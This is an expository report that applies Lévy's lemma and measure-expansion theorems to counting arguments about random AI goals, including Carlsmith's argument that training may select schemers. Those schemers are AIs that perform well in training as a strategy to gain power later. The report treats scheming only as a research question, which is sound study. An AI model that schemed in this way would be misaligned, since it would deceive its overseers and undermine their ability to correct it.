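# Lévy's lemma, expanding sets and verdicts about random AI goals

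## Random goals, and the two questions geometry raises about them

In writing about AI risk, a counting argument is an inference from the range of goals an AI could have to the kind it probably will have. Its premises are that a capable AI could pursue almost any goal, and that only a few of those goals would be acceptable to humans if such an AI pursued them. Its conclusion is that the AI will probably end up with an unacceptable goal unless something selects strongly for the acceptable ones.

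The opening premise comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who held that intelligence and goals can vary independently of each other. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, illustrates it with an AI of any intelligence you like whose only aim is to make paperclips, or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. From there it is a short way to what one can call a random-goal verdict: a claim about what share of goals, drawn at random, is acceptable or has some other property. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, a blog essay hostile to this reasoning, quotes a blunt one. A superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy, because it would be unlikely to hit by accident on a preference for a diverse civilisation of sentient beings. (A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better.)

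Gallow's own verdicts concern a different property, namely which choices a rational agent would tend to make if its desires were a random sample. He grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are such a sample, and finds a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He thinks these biases lend at best weak support to the conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome.

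A random goal is different from random behaviour, and the danger comes from an agent pursuing such a goal competently. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare two humanoid robots. One is controlled by an untrained neural network, and it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly generated reward function. Reward functions are the usual formal model of goals in reinforcement learning (training by reward). This second robot would do everything in its power to bring about whatever the function scores highly, which may look nothing like the present world.

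### Carlsmith's version and the main objection

The most debated version is about scheming. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asked how likely training is to produce a schemer, an AI that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during a training episode. To do well without scheming, the AI needs a fairly specific goal: the coins, something that tracks them closely, or the reward itself. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because good behaviour in training would serve any of them, provided that scheming works as a strategy. In this sense there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so other things equal, one should expect training to select a schemer.

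Carlsmith called this the strict counting argument and gave more weight to a "hazy" one, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. He objected that the strict argument treats training as a uniform draw from all high-scoring models. If there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for each goal of any other kind, and each training step can halve the number of candidates, then 100 extra steps cancel those odds. A large training run may have more than a million steps.

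Belrose and Pope (2024) objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning implies neural networks will memorise their training data and fail on everything else, since far more functions do that than generalise. In practice, networks generalise. They traced the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give all possibilities equal probability when one knows of no reason to favour any.

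People still argue from the premise that an AI could have many possible goals. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to...*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. A preference for smooth arm movements, for approving looks or for bright colours would produce a red barn.

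Whoever is right about training, every counting argument includes a claim about how much of some space the acceptable goals fill. Spaces with very many dimensions have some odd properties, and two theorems about them bear on such claims. To apply the theorems, we first have to represent goals as points.

### A goal as a point

Suppose a plot of land can become only a park, a car park or a landfill. A goal for the plot assigns one number to each outcome, so the goal (2, 1, −2) ranks the park first and the landfill last. We can treat the three numbers as the coordinates of a point in ordinary space. The goal space, the set of all goals under consideration, then has three dimensions. With 10,000 possible outcomes, a goal is a list of 10,000 numbers and the goal space has 10,000 dimensions. Lengths and distances work as they do in three dimensions. A goal's length is the square root of the sum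 of its squared numbers, and the distance between two goals is the length of their difference. We write n for the dimension and use n = 10,000 as the standard example.

Formal work on AI goals already represents them this way. Gallow models desires as a function that assigns a number to each way the world could be, and Marklund and colleagues assign a reward to each outcome. But Belrose and Pope think a trained network need not contain anything like such a list, and they treat talk of an AI's goals as a way of summarising its behaviour.

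Many points in this space represent the same goal for practical purposes. Doubling (2, 1, −2) gives (4, 2, −4), and an AI maximising either one would make the same choices, including choices between gambles. In *STARC*, a paper on how to measure the difference between reward functions, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that ordinary distance is a poor measure of how much two goals differ. (2, 1, −2) and (4, 2, −4) are 3 units apart, while (0.02, 0.01, −0.02) and its reverse, (−0.02, −0.01, 0.02), are only 0.06 apart despite ranking the three outcomes in opposite orders.

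The remedy is to divide each goal by its own length. The length of (2, 1, −2) is 3, so it becomes (2/3, 1/3, −2/3), and (4, 2, −4) becomes the same point. Every goal except total indifference now lies exactly one unit from the origin, on the unit sphere. The straight-line distance between two goals ranges from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they are exact opposites. Adding the same number to the value of every outcome also changes no choices. Subtracting a goal's average before dividing removes this difference and reduces the number of dimensions by one, which hardly matters when there are 10,000. Skalse and colleagues also divide by a length, after removing other differences that don't affect how a goal ranks courses of action.

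On the unit sphere in 10,000 dimensions, the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 0.01 in size. Moving a distance of 0.1 can mean shifting a single coordinate by ten times that size, or shifting every coordinate by a tenth of it. Two goals 0.1 apart can therefore differ greatly in how they value one outcome, or slightly in how they value all of them.

### The acceptable set and its measure

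The acceptable set is the set of goals that an argument counts as good enough for humans if a capable AI pursued them. Someone has to decide where the set ends, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two reference values for decisions of this sort. Baseline value is what humans get if nobody deploys the AI. Orthogonal value, which is lower, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The definition needs the lower value because a robot that knocks over a vase has already fallen below baseline, though hardly anyone would call that a catastrophe. The degree of catastrophe depends on how far performance has dropped from baseline towards orthogonal value. The paper grades the average performance of a way of designing agents, but this report applies the scale to single goals, where the acceptable set could end at different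 points. A set that ends at baseline is smaller than one that excludes only the goals leading most of the way down to orthogonal value.

In the toy case, suppose the park is the only acceptable outcome and the AI can bring about whichever outcome it rates highest. The acceptable set is then every goal whose first number is the largest. Counting goals can't tell us how big this set is, because there are infinitely many goals inside it and infinitely many outside. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that an infinite goal space needs a measure instead of a count. Similarly, a dartboard's bull's-eye and the rest of the board both contain infinitely many points, so the chance of a random throw hitting the bull's-eye depends on area.

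A measure is a rule that gives each set of goals a probability between 0 and 1. Under the uniform measure on the unit sphere, that probability is the fraction of the surface the set covers. The measure below is uniform unless stated otherwise, and p is the measure of the acceptable set. In the plot of land example, p is 1/3 because, by symmetry, each of the three outcomes is the favourite equally often. With 10,000 outcomes, 100 of them acceptable, p is 1/100 for the same reason.

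A stricter standard requires a goal to rank all the outcomes in the order humans do. With three outcomes, p drops to 1/6, and with ten it is 1 in 3,628,800. Much of the apparent disagreement about how vast goal space is can come from the choice of how much a goal has to get right.

The uniform measure is a disputed choice. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) notes that nobody can compute a probability of catastrophe before settling which distribution the AI's goal comes from.

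### Scores, and functions without cliffs

Verdicts often depend on giving each goal a numerical score and comparing it with a threshold. A natural score is similarity to human values, calculated by multiplying two goals on the unit sphere coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. If humans' goal for the plot is (2/3, 1/3, −2/3), it scores 1 against itself and its reverse scores −1. An AI with the goal (1/3, 2/3, −2/3) would build the car park, even though its goal scores 8/9, or about 0.89, which is close to the maximum of 1.

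The theorems require scores that do not change too abruptly. On a road that never slopes by more than 10 per cent, someone who walks 50 metres ends up at most 5 metres higher or lower. Height along such a road is a Lipschitz function, which means that its value changes by at most L times the distance moved. L is called the Lipschitz constant, and for this road it is 0.1. Height at a cliff edge has no such constant, because it jumps without any horizontal movement.

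Similarity to a fixed goal is a Lipschitz function on the unit sphere with L = 1, so two goals that are 0.1 apart never differ by more than 0.1 in similarity. But the label "acceptable" or "unacceptable" changes abruptly at the edge of the acceptable set. The result of optimising a goal can also change abruptly. If a goal rates the park and the car park almost equally, a tiny change in the goal can change which one gets built.

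### The two questions

Does high dimension make verdicts about random goals nearly unanimous? By Lévy's lemma, a Lipschitz function on a high-dimensional sphere is close to its median at almost every point. If the lemma applies to a score, nearly all random goals score nearly the same. Almost every goal then fails if the threshold is some way above that common value, and passes if it is some way below. The near-unanimity would be real, but it would depend on where someone had set the threshold.

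Does high dimension put nearly every goal close to an acceptable one? The expansion of a set is the set plus every point within a given distance of it. In high dimensions, expansions grow so fast that any set that is not too small comes within a short distance of almost every point. The relevant distance is to the nearest acceptable goal, which may be some way from humans' own. The car-park goal above is 0.47 from the human goal, but some goals that put the park narrowly first are only about 0.24 from the car-park goal.

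Both answers could be yes. Almost every goal might fail the test while almost every goal sits close to one that passes.

Closeness matters because some of the argument is about near misses. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe caring about humans in the right way as a "narrow target" and expect that barely missing it would probably be catastrophic. If most goals lie just outside the acceptable set, near misses are typical. That helps only if a short step on the sphere corresponds to a small correction that engineers could find and make. An acceptable goal may also lie a short step from unacceptable ones.

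Neither question can be answered without first choosing a score, a distance and a measure. Similarity to human values changes gradually between nearby goals, but the value humans actually receive may change abruptly. Two goals that are close on the sphere can still lead a capable AI to different outcomes. A set that fills a third of the sphere under the uniform measure may have a probability near 0 or near 1 under the distribution that a particular training method produces.

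No published work appears to derive verdicts about random AI goals from the two theorems. The theorems have published proofs, as do many results about reward functions and classifiers. Several of the steps connecting the theorems to those results are new, and this report labels them "derived here".

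## What the theorems say and why they hold

The expansion theorem concerns any set A that covers at least half of the unit sphere in n dimensions. Expand A by a straight-line distance d, and the result has measure at least

1 − 2exp(−nd²/2),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The lecture notes *Measure Concentration for the Sphere* state the theorem in this form. The shape of A makes no difference. It can be one solid patch or a billion scattered specks, as long as they add up to half the sphere.

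For n = 10,000 and d = 0.03, nd²/2 is 4.5 and exp(−4.5) is about 0.011, so the expansion covers at least 97.8 per cent of the sphere. At d = 0.05 it leaves out less than 1 part in 100,000. Both values of d are tiny compared with the distance between two random points on this sphere, which is about 1.41. The squared distance between two points is 2 minus twice their similarity, and random points have a similarity near 0, so their distance is about √2. A random point is therefore almost always within 0.03 of some member of A, even though it is about 1.41 from a typical member.

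The natural unit of distance here is 1/√n, which is 0.01 when n is 10,000. Expanding A by three or four of these units takes in nearly everything. Below about 1.7 units, the formula guarantees less than the half that A already covers, so it is uninformative. The textbook chapter *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* proves a sharper bound, showing that the expansion misses at most ½exp(−nd²/2), a quarter of what the formula above allows. That result measures distance along the surface, but it also holds for straight-line distance, because the straight line between two points is never longer than the route along the surface. The formula above is accurate enough for what follows.

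### Why a cap is the worst case

A hemisphere expands the least of all sets that cover half the sphere. Klartag (2026), in *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions*, gives Paul Lévy's general result. A spherical cap (the part of a sphere on one side of a flat cut) expands the least, at every distance, of all sets with the same measure. A set expands outward from its boundary, and a cap has the smallest boundary for its size, as a disc does in the plane. A set with a ragged edge, or one in many pieces, has more boundary to expand from.

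One proof, given in full in Klartag's *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (2025), uses reflections. Among the sets that cover half the sphere and have the smallest possible expansion, we choose the one with the most area in the southern hemisphere. If this set leaves a gap in the south, it must have some area in the north to make up its half. We can then place a mirror through the centre of the sphere so that a northern patch of the set reflects onto the southern gap. We move each point of the set on the northern patch's side of the mirror to its mirror image, unless the set already contains that image.

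Reflection preserves area, so the set still covers half the sphere. Its expansion has not grown, because two points on the same side of a mirror are at least as close to each other as one is to the other's reflection. But more of the set now lies in the south, which contradicts our choice of the most southern set. So there was no gap, and the set was the southern hemisphere.

The last step is to find how much of the sphere lies within d of a hemisphere. The share is large because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. A slice through the sphere at height 0.03 above the equator is a smaller sphere with radius 0.99955, which is less than 0.05 per cent shorter than the equator's radius. But the size of a slice depends on its radius raised to nearly the 10,000th power, so this slice is only about 1 per cent as large as the equator. At height 0.1, the slice's size is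 practically zero compared with the equator's.

Any point can serve as the north pole, so most of the sphere's area lies close to whichever equator we choose. If we put humans' goal at the pole, another goal's height above the equator measures how similar it is to theirs.

The edge of a hemisphere is the equator itself. Even a cap with only a tenth of the sphere's area has its edge at a height of about 0.013, since there is so little area further up. The edge of any cap of moderate size therefore runs through the most crowded part of the sphere, and moving it slightly takes in a great deal. The effect depends on dimension:

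| Dimension n | Share of the sphere within 0.03 of a hemisphere |
|---|---|
| 3 | 51.5% |
| 100 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% |

The heights of random points on an ordinary sphere are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a fact that Klartag traces to Archimedes. A strip 0.03 wide therefore adds only 1.5 per cent of the sphere's area.

### A proof from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality

A slightly weaker version of the theorem has a short proof that needs no caps. Klartag credits the proof to Mikhail Gromov and Vitali Milman. It starts from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality of 1887, which relates the volumes of two sets to the volume of their sum, and needs only a consequence about midpoints. If S and T are two sets in n-dimensional space, the midpoints of all segments joining a point of S to a point of T form a set whose volume is at least the square root of (volume of S × volume of T).

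For example, let S be a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high, and T a rectangle 1 wide and 4 high. Both have area 4, so the midpoints must fill an area of at least 4. They fill a square with sides of 2.5 and an area of 6.25. For boxes with parallel sides, the inequality holds because the geometric mean of several numbers never exceeds their ordinary average. The proof extends this to other shapes by approximating each shape with a finite number of boxes. Parallel cuts then repeatedly divide both shapes in the same proportion until each piece is a single box.

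The proof of the expansion theorem has five steps.

1. Let B be the set of points on the sphere that are more than d away from A. We want to show that B is small.
2. Join every point of A to the centre of the sphere with a straight line, and do the same for B. This gives two solid sets inside the unit ball. Each fills the same fraction of the ball as the original set covers of the sphere.
3. Take a point of A and a point of B. The line between them passes beneath the surface, and by Pythagoras the squared distance from the centre to its midpoint is 1 minus a quarter of the squared distance between the points. The points are more than d apart, so this is less than 1 − d²/4. Points deeper inside the two solid sets obey the same limit, for any d up to √3.
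4. All the midpoints therefore fit into a ball of radius √(1 − d²/4). In n dimensions, this smaller ball fills a fraction (1 − d²/4)^(n/2) of the unit ball.
5. By the midpoint inequality, the midpoints fill a fraction of at least √(measure of A × measure of B). Combining this with step 4 and squaring, we find that measure of A × measure of B is at most (1 − d²/4)^n, which is at most exp(−nd²/4). Since A has measure at least 1/2, B has measure at most 2exp(−nd²/4).

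Klartag's own version extends A and B only a little way beneath the surface and leaves the constants unspecified. *Measure Concentration for the Sphere* extends A and B all the way to the centre, which gives explicit constants. The exponent contains a 4 where the full theorem has a 2, so the short proof needs steps about 1.41 times as long to reach the same guarantee. With n = 10,000, it guarantees 79 per cent at d = 0.03 and 97.8 per cent at d = 0.042.

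The dimension matters at step 4. If d is 0.1, the smaller ball has a radius of 0.99875 but fills only about 4 millionths of the unit ball. If A and B each covered nearly half of the sphere, their midpoints would have to fill nearly half of the unit ball, which is far more than the smaller ball can hold. Two large sets on a high-dimensional sphere therefore can't be even 0.1 apart.

### From sets to scores, and back

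Lévy's lemma follows in a few lines. Let f be a Lipschitz function on the sphere with constant L, and let M be its median, so that f is at most M on at least half of the sphere and at least M on at least half. Let A be the set where f is at most M. Moving a distance d from a point in A raises f by at most Ld, so f is at most M + Ld everywhere in the expansion of A by d.

Now choose a margin t and expand A by t/L. Values above M + t can occur only outside this expansion, on a set with measure at most 2exp(−nt²/2L²). The same argument, starting from the set where f is at least M, limits the values below M − t. Adding the two, f differs from its median by more than t on at most

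4exp(−nt²/2L²)

of the sphere. The better constants in *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* reduce the 4 to a 1.

With n = 10,000 and L = 1, the function is within 0.03 of its median on at least 95.6 per cent of the sphere, or 98.9 per cent with the better constants. Its values at two opposite points can still differ by 2. Keith Ball, in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, calls such a function "practically constant" because the exceptional points take up so little of the sphere. The average could be used instead of the median, since the two differ by at most 0.0063 for these values of n and L.

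The band around the median that the lemma guarantees widens in proportion to L. If L is 100 instead of 1, the same guarantee covers a band of 3 on either side of the median instead of 0.03. The lemma gives no guarantee for a function that jumps.

Conversely, the expansion theorem follows if any function with L = 1 exceeds its median by more than d on at most 2exp(−nd²/2) of the sphere. Let A be any set with measure at least 1/2, and let f be the distance from a point to the nearest part of A. This function has L = 1, because moving a point by some amount changes its distance from A by at most that amount. Zero is a median of f, because f is never negative and is zero on A, which covers at least half the sphere. The points where f exceeds d are exactly those outside the expansion of A by d, so their measure is at most 2exp(−nd²/2), which is the expansion theorem.

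The near-constancy of smooth scores and the rapid growth of large sets are therefore equivalent. The argument doesn't depend on the sphere. Ledoux's *The concentration of measure phenomenon* defines a "concentration function" for any space that has a distance and a probability measure. For each distance r, it is the largest share of the space that can remain uncovered when a set of measure at least 1/2 is expanded by r. Lipschitz functions are nearly constant exactly when this function falls quickly as r grows.

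### Bell curves, uniform draws and strings of bits

Someone who wanted to generate a random goal would probably not begin with a sphere. A more obvious method is to draw each of the n utilities independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The resulting measure on goal space is the standard Gaussian measure, and it has its own expansion theorem. If A has Gaussian measure at least 1/2, then the points within a distance r of A have measure at least

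1 − exp(−r²/2).

The bound no longer depends on the dimension, so an expansion by 3 covers at least 98.9 per cent of the probability whether a goal has ten utilities or ten million. The worst case is now a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut.

As Ball remarks, this looks much weaker than the theorem for the sphere but is more or less equivalent to it. The reason is that a Gaussian goal's length is typically about √n. For n = 10,000, at least 98.9 per cent of goals have lengths between 97 and 103, so they lie in a thin shell of radius 100. Shrinking that shell to radius 1 shrinks the distance of 3 to 0.03, the figure we had for the sphere. Because its coordinates are independent bell-curve draws, a Gaussian goal is equally likely to point in any direction, so dividing it by its length gives an exactly uniform random point on the unit sphere.

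Suppose instead that each utility is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* derives this case from the Gaussian one. Replacing each Gaussian number with the probability of drawing a lower one gives a uniform number between 0 and 1. This shrinks every distance by a factor of at least 2.5, so an expansion by r misses at most ½exp(−πr²) of the goals, which is about 2 per cent for r = 1. With 10,000 utilities, two random goals of this kind are about 41 apart.

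A goal can also be a list of yes-or-no judgements, one for each outcome, which makes it a string of n bits. The distance between two strings is the number of bits one has to flip to turn one into the other. Take any set that contains at least half of the 2^n strings. By a bound that Ledoux gives, the share of strings within r flips of the set is at least

1 − exp(−r²/2n).

If a set contains at least half of all 10,000-bit strings, then at least 98.9 per cent of all strings are within 300 bit flips of it. By comparison, two random strings differ in about 5,000 places. One such set is the strings with no more than 5,000 ones. The number of ones in a random string averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so it rarely exceeds 5,150. Flipping 150 ones to zeros is therefore almost always enough to get a random string into the set.

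Ledoux's bound holds for any list of n entries drawn independently, not just fair coin tosses, even if every entry has a different distribution. Bernard Maurey proved a similar bound for rankings in 1979. In that setting, a goal is an ordering of n outcomes, and the distance between two goals is the number of positions at which they differ.

### Lévy, Milman and Gromov

Ledoux begins the history with Émile Borel, who in 1914 gave a geometric form of the law of large numbers. In a high-dimensional cube, almost all the volume lies close to the flat slice through the centre where the coordinates sum to zero. Lévy proved the result for functions on the sphere in 1919, and Ledoux credits Erhard Schmidt with the 1948 theorem about caps.

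The subject began to grow quickly around 1970, when Milman used Lévy's inequality to give a new proof of a theorem by Aryeh Dvoretzky. According to the theorem, every symmetric convex body of high dimension has a slice, also of fairly high dimension, that is almost an ellipsoid. Milman chose the slice at random. After the body is suitably stretched, the distance from its centre to its surface varies smoothly with direction. By Lévy's inequality, that distance is then nearly the same in almost all directions, so a random slice is likely to be nearly round.

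In 1987 Gromov and Milman extended the expansion theorem from round spheres to the surfaces of other "uniformly convex" bodies, in which the midpoint between any two distant points on the surface lies well inside. Step 3 of the proof above relied on this property. A cube lacks it, because two distant points on the same face have their midpoint on that face. *Localization Technique on the Sphere and the Gromov–Milman Theorem* (Alesker, 1998) gives a simpler proof of Gromov and Milman's result.

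### What the theorems assume

All of these results require a measure and a distance that are compatible. The measure must spread its probability without leaving wide gaps, and no single feature of a goal can outweigh all the rest in the distance.

If the distance is badly chosen, expanding a set that holds half of the total may add nothing. Suppose all 2^10,000 strings of bits are still equally likely, but flipping the first bit counts as a distance of 1,000 and flipping any other bit counts as 1. The strings that begin with 0 make up half of the total, and every other string is at least 1,000 away from them, so expanding this set by 300, or even by 999, adds no strings (derived here). Ledoux's bound for weighted flips accounts for this by replacing n in the formula with the sum of the squared weights. That sum is about 1 million, compared with 10,000 when every flip counts as 1, which is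 too large for the bound to guarantee anything useful at a distance of 300.

Concentration can fail just as badly when the measure is uneven. If half of the probability is on goals within 0.1 of some point on the unit sphere, and the other half is on goals within 0.1 of the opposite point, then the first cluster has measure 1/2 and the gap between the clusters is at least 1.8 (derived here). Expanding the first cluster by 0.03, 0.1 or even 1.7 therefore leaves its measure at 1/2. A Lipschitz score can also be split between two extremes. Similarity to the centre of the first cluster has L = 1, but it is at least 0.995 for half of the goals and at most −0.995 for the other half. Raising the dimension from 10,000 to 10 million changes none of these figures.

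Clusters can also be hard to notice. Suppose two Gaussian clouds in 10,000 dimensions each hold half of the probability, and their centres are 50 apart (derived here). Two goals from the same cloud are typically about 141 apart, and two goals from different clouds about 150, so the gap would be hard to detect from a list of distances between pairs. But along the line that joins the centres, each cloud has a standard deviation of only 1. If the space is cut halfway between the centres, each side has measure 1/2. Expanding one side by 3 would take in nearly everything if there were a single cloud, but here even expanding it by 20 adds almost nothing. The theorems still hold inside each cloud, so a score with L = 1 is nearly constant on each, but the two constants can be 50 apart.

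## When a verdict applies to nearly all goals or nearly none

By Lévy's lemma, nearly all random goals score nearly the same, so a verdict about them can be mixed only if its threshold is close to that score. To see how close, suppose the score has Lipschitz constant L and median m, and a goal is acceptable if it scores at least c, where c is above m.

Matousek and Vondrak, in *Probabilistic Method*, a set of lecture notes, state the lemma separately for each side of the median. By the upper half, the share of acceptable goals (the application to goals is derived here) is at most

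2exp(−n(c − m)²/2L²).

If c is below m instead, the same expression limits the share of goals that fail.

A goal with the median score m has to move at least (c − m)/L on the sphere to reach the threshold c, because its score rises by at most L per unit moved. The bound is below 1 per cent when this distance is 3.3/√n and below one in a billion when it is 6.6/√n. A verdict can therefore be mixed, with at least 1 per cent of goals on each side, only if the threshold lies within about 3.3L/√n of the median. For L = 1, this range is 0.33 either side of the median when n is 100, 0.033 when n is 10,000 and 0.0033 when n is a million.

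Changing the scale of the score makes no difference. If we multiply every score by 100, the Lipschitz constant L and the gap between the threshold and the median both grow by the same factor. A threshold inside the window doesn't guarantee a mixed verdict. If the score varies less than L allows, the verdict can still apply to nearly all goals or nearly none.

### Similarity to human values

The similarity score from the plot of land is the main example. For two goals of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they are at right angles.

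The median cosine between a random goal and human values is 0, because every goal has a reverse with the opposite cosine. If we rotate the sphere so that human values lie along the first coordinate axis, the cosine is the random goal's first coordinate, which has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or 0.01 for n = 10,000.

Klartag gives the exact distribution. The probability of a cosine near t is proportional to (1 − t²)^((n−3)/2), which is very close to a bell curve when n is large. Adding up these probabilities for n = 10,000 gives the share of random goals that pass at each threshold (derived here):

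| Lowest acceptable cosine | Share of random goals that pass |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | all but 1 in 1.7 × 10^23 |
| −0.03 | 99.9% |
| −0.01 | 84% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 16% |
| 0.03 | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1.7 × 10^23 |

Lévy's lemma alone would give a probability of 1 in 2.6 × 10^21 for the last row, which is too high by a factor of about 65, but the difference hardly matters at this scale. Drawing a goal with a cosine of 0.1 at random is about as likely as tossing 77 heads in a row. In information theory terms, finding one takes 77 bits of selection.

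A cosine of 0.1 is a low standard. It means an angle of 84 degrees, and two goals at that angle are 1.34 apart on the sphere, against 1.41 for a typical random pair. The AI that built a car park where humans wanted a park had a cosine of 0.89. Yet the share of random goals that meet the threshold rises from virtually none at 0.1 to virtually all at −0.1. That interval is a tenth of the cosine's full range, and nearly all of the change occurs in the middle of it.

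Scores of the cosine type vary more from goal to goal than any other smooth scores with the same average squared slope. Klartag cites the Poincaré inequality for the sphere, by which the variance of a smooth score is at most its average squared slope divided by n − 1. Only scores of the cosine type reach this maximum.

### Bostock's model and the cost of each dimension

In 2024 Bostock built a model of AI and human goals around this cosine in *Introducing Statistical Utility Mechanics*, a post on LessWrong. The state of the world is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, and it follows the standard Gaussian measure before anyone acts. An agent's goal is also a list of n numbers. The agent values a state by multiplying each number in its goal by the matching number in the state and adding the results. An agent's power is how much it can change the probabilities of the states,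 measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

An agent uses its power best by shifting the whole distribution in the direction of its own goal. Humans then gain the length of the shift multiplied by the cosine between that goal and theirs. An AI with a cosine of 0.1 therefore gives humans a tenth of what an equally powerful agent with their goal would, and an AI with a typical random goal helps or harms them by about a hundredth of what that agent would give (derived here).

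Bostock then calculated how much someone would have to optimise the AI's goal, starting from a random one, to raise its cosine above a chosen level. The amount of optimisation needed grew in proportion to the dimension, whatever the level. Bostock found this numerically and thought it unsurprising, since each dimension adds another mostly independent thing to get right.

A simple bound on caps leads to the same conclusion. *Mathematics++ Practicals 4* (2022), an exercise sheet from Charles University in Prague, gives a hint for proving it. The goals whose cosine with human values is at least c form a cap around those values. Joining every point of the cap to the centre of the sphere gives a solid cone. For c up to about 0.7, this cone fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − c²), so the cap's share of the sphere is at most (1 − c²)^(n/2). Each extra dimension multiplies this bound by √(1 − c²).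 When c is 0.1, this factor is 0.995, so the bound halves every 138 dimensions, which adds roughly one bit. When c is 0.5, it takes only about five dimensions to add a bit.

The exact shares for a threshold of 0.1 follow this pattern once n is large (derived here):

| Dimension n | Share of goals with a cosine of at least 0.1 | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 10 |
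| 10,000 | 1 in 1.7 × 10^23 | 77 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10^220 | 731 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^2185 | 7,258 |

Discarding every random goal with a cosine below 0.1 is one way to change the distribution of goals, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is exactly the number of bits in the last column.

The post then considers people who try to align an AI by letting it act, watching what happens and correcting its goal. In its model, the information they can expect from each action equals the amount of optimisation the AI applied to the world. They learn about a bad goal only as fast as the AI pursues it, so the total harm before they succeed also grows in proportion to n. With further assumptions about how power and dimension increase as AI systems grow, Bostock predicts that harms will rise very steeply at around human level.

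The proportional growth with n is solid because it follows from the shape of the sphere. The prediction about harm is much weaker because it assumes that the AI starts with a uniformly random goal and that people can learn about this goal only by watching the AI act. Bostock acknowledges that the model omits several things, some of which would make alignment easier and others harder.

### When only a few numbers matter

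For some verdicts, the share of goals that pass stays well away from 0 and 100 per cent however many dimensions there are. Suppose we draw each of a goal's utilities from a bell curve and call the goal acceptable if its utility for one particular outcome is at least one standard deviation above average. About 16 per cent of goals pass, whether there are 99 other utilities or 10 million, because the test depends on only that one.

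On the unit sphere, a point passes the same test if one particular coordinate is at least 1/√n. The share that passes is 21 per cent in three dimensions, 17 per cent in ten, and 16 per cent in a hundred or more (derived here). The coordinate has L = 1 and a median of 0, so the threshold is always 1/√n from the median, well inside the window for a mixed verdict. Lévy's lemma still holds, but it gives no useful information because its upper bound on the share that passes is 2exp(−1/2), or about 1.2, and no share can exceed 1.

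We could also multiply the coordinate by √n, so that the threshold stays at 1 in every dimension. The Lipschitz constant of the rescaled score is then √n, which grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of dimension. By contrast, a fixed cosine threshold of 0.1 gets farther from the median when measured in units of 1/√n, from one unit at n = 100 to ten units at n = 10,000.

Gromov's "observable diameter" expresses the same difference. Ledoux describes it as the greatest width needed to hold nearly all the values (say, all but 1 in 10 billion) of any score with L = 1. The unit sphere has a true diameter of 2 in every dimension, but its observable diameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is at most about 0.14 for n = 10,000. The observable diameter of Gaussian space doesn't shrink as n grows, so a difference of one standard deviation in a single utility is just as visible among 10 million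 utilities as among ten.

The exception extends to any fixed number of coordinates. A few coordinates of a random point on a high-dimensional sphere behave almost exactly like independent draws from a bell curve, a result that Ledoux calls Poincaré's lemma. If a goal is acceptable when it assigns above-average value to ten particular outcomes, about 1 goal in 1,024 passes in every high dimension. If it has to place all ten at least one standard deviation above average, about 1 in 100 million passes (derived here). These shares fall quickly as requirements are added, but adding outcomes that have no requirements doesn't change them.

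So anyone making a counting argument from the enormous number of possible outcomes also has to show that most of them affect whether a goal is acceptable. The single-coordinate test is a poor guide to safety because, with 10,000 outcomes, a goal that only just passes typically rates about 1,600 other outcomes higher, and an AI free to choose would bring about one of those. Tests based on the outcome an optimiser picks need separate treatment, because its pick can change abruptly when the goal barely changes.

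Mixed verdicts can also arise when many numbers matter but interact. Matousek and Vondrak give an example that we can read as a score for goals made of yes-or-no judgements. Suppose there are 10,000 judgements, each with a 1 per cent chance of being "yes", and the first 5,000 form 2,500 pairs. The score is the number of pairs in which both judgements are "yes", multiplied by the number of "yes" judgements among the other 5,000.

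The second count is reliably close to 50. But the chance of a double "yes" in a given pair is only 1 in 10,000, so about 78 per cent of goals have no such pair and score 0. The remaining 22 per cent score around 50 or more. The average score is 12.5, but hardly any goal scores close to that. With a threshold of 25, about 22 per cent of goals pass. This share stays the same for larger n if the chance of a "yes" shrinks as 1/√n and the threshold grows as √n.

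Changing one judgement alters this score by at most a half on average, which is small compared with the average score of 12.5. But for a few goals, changing a single judgement moves the score between zero and its full value. Matousek and Vondrak warn that a small average effect is generally not enough for concentration, and that a function may fail to meet the conditions of these theorems simply because it isn't concentrated.

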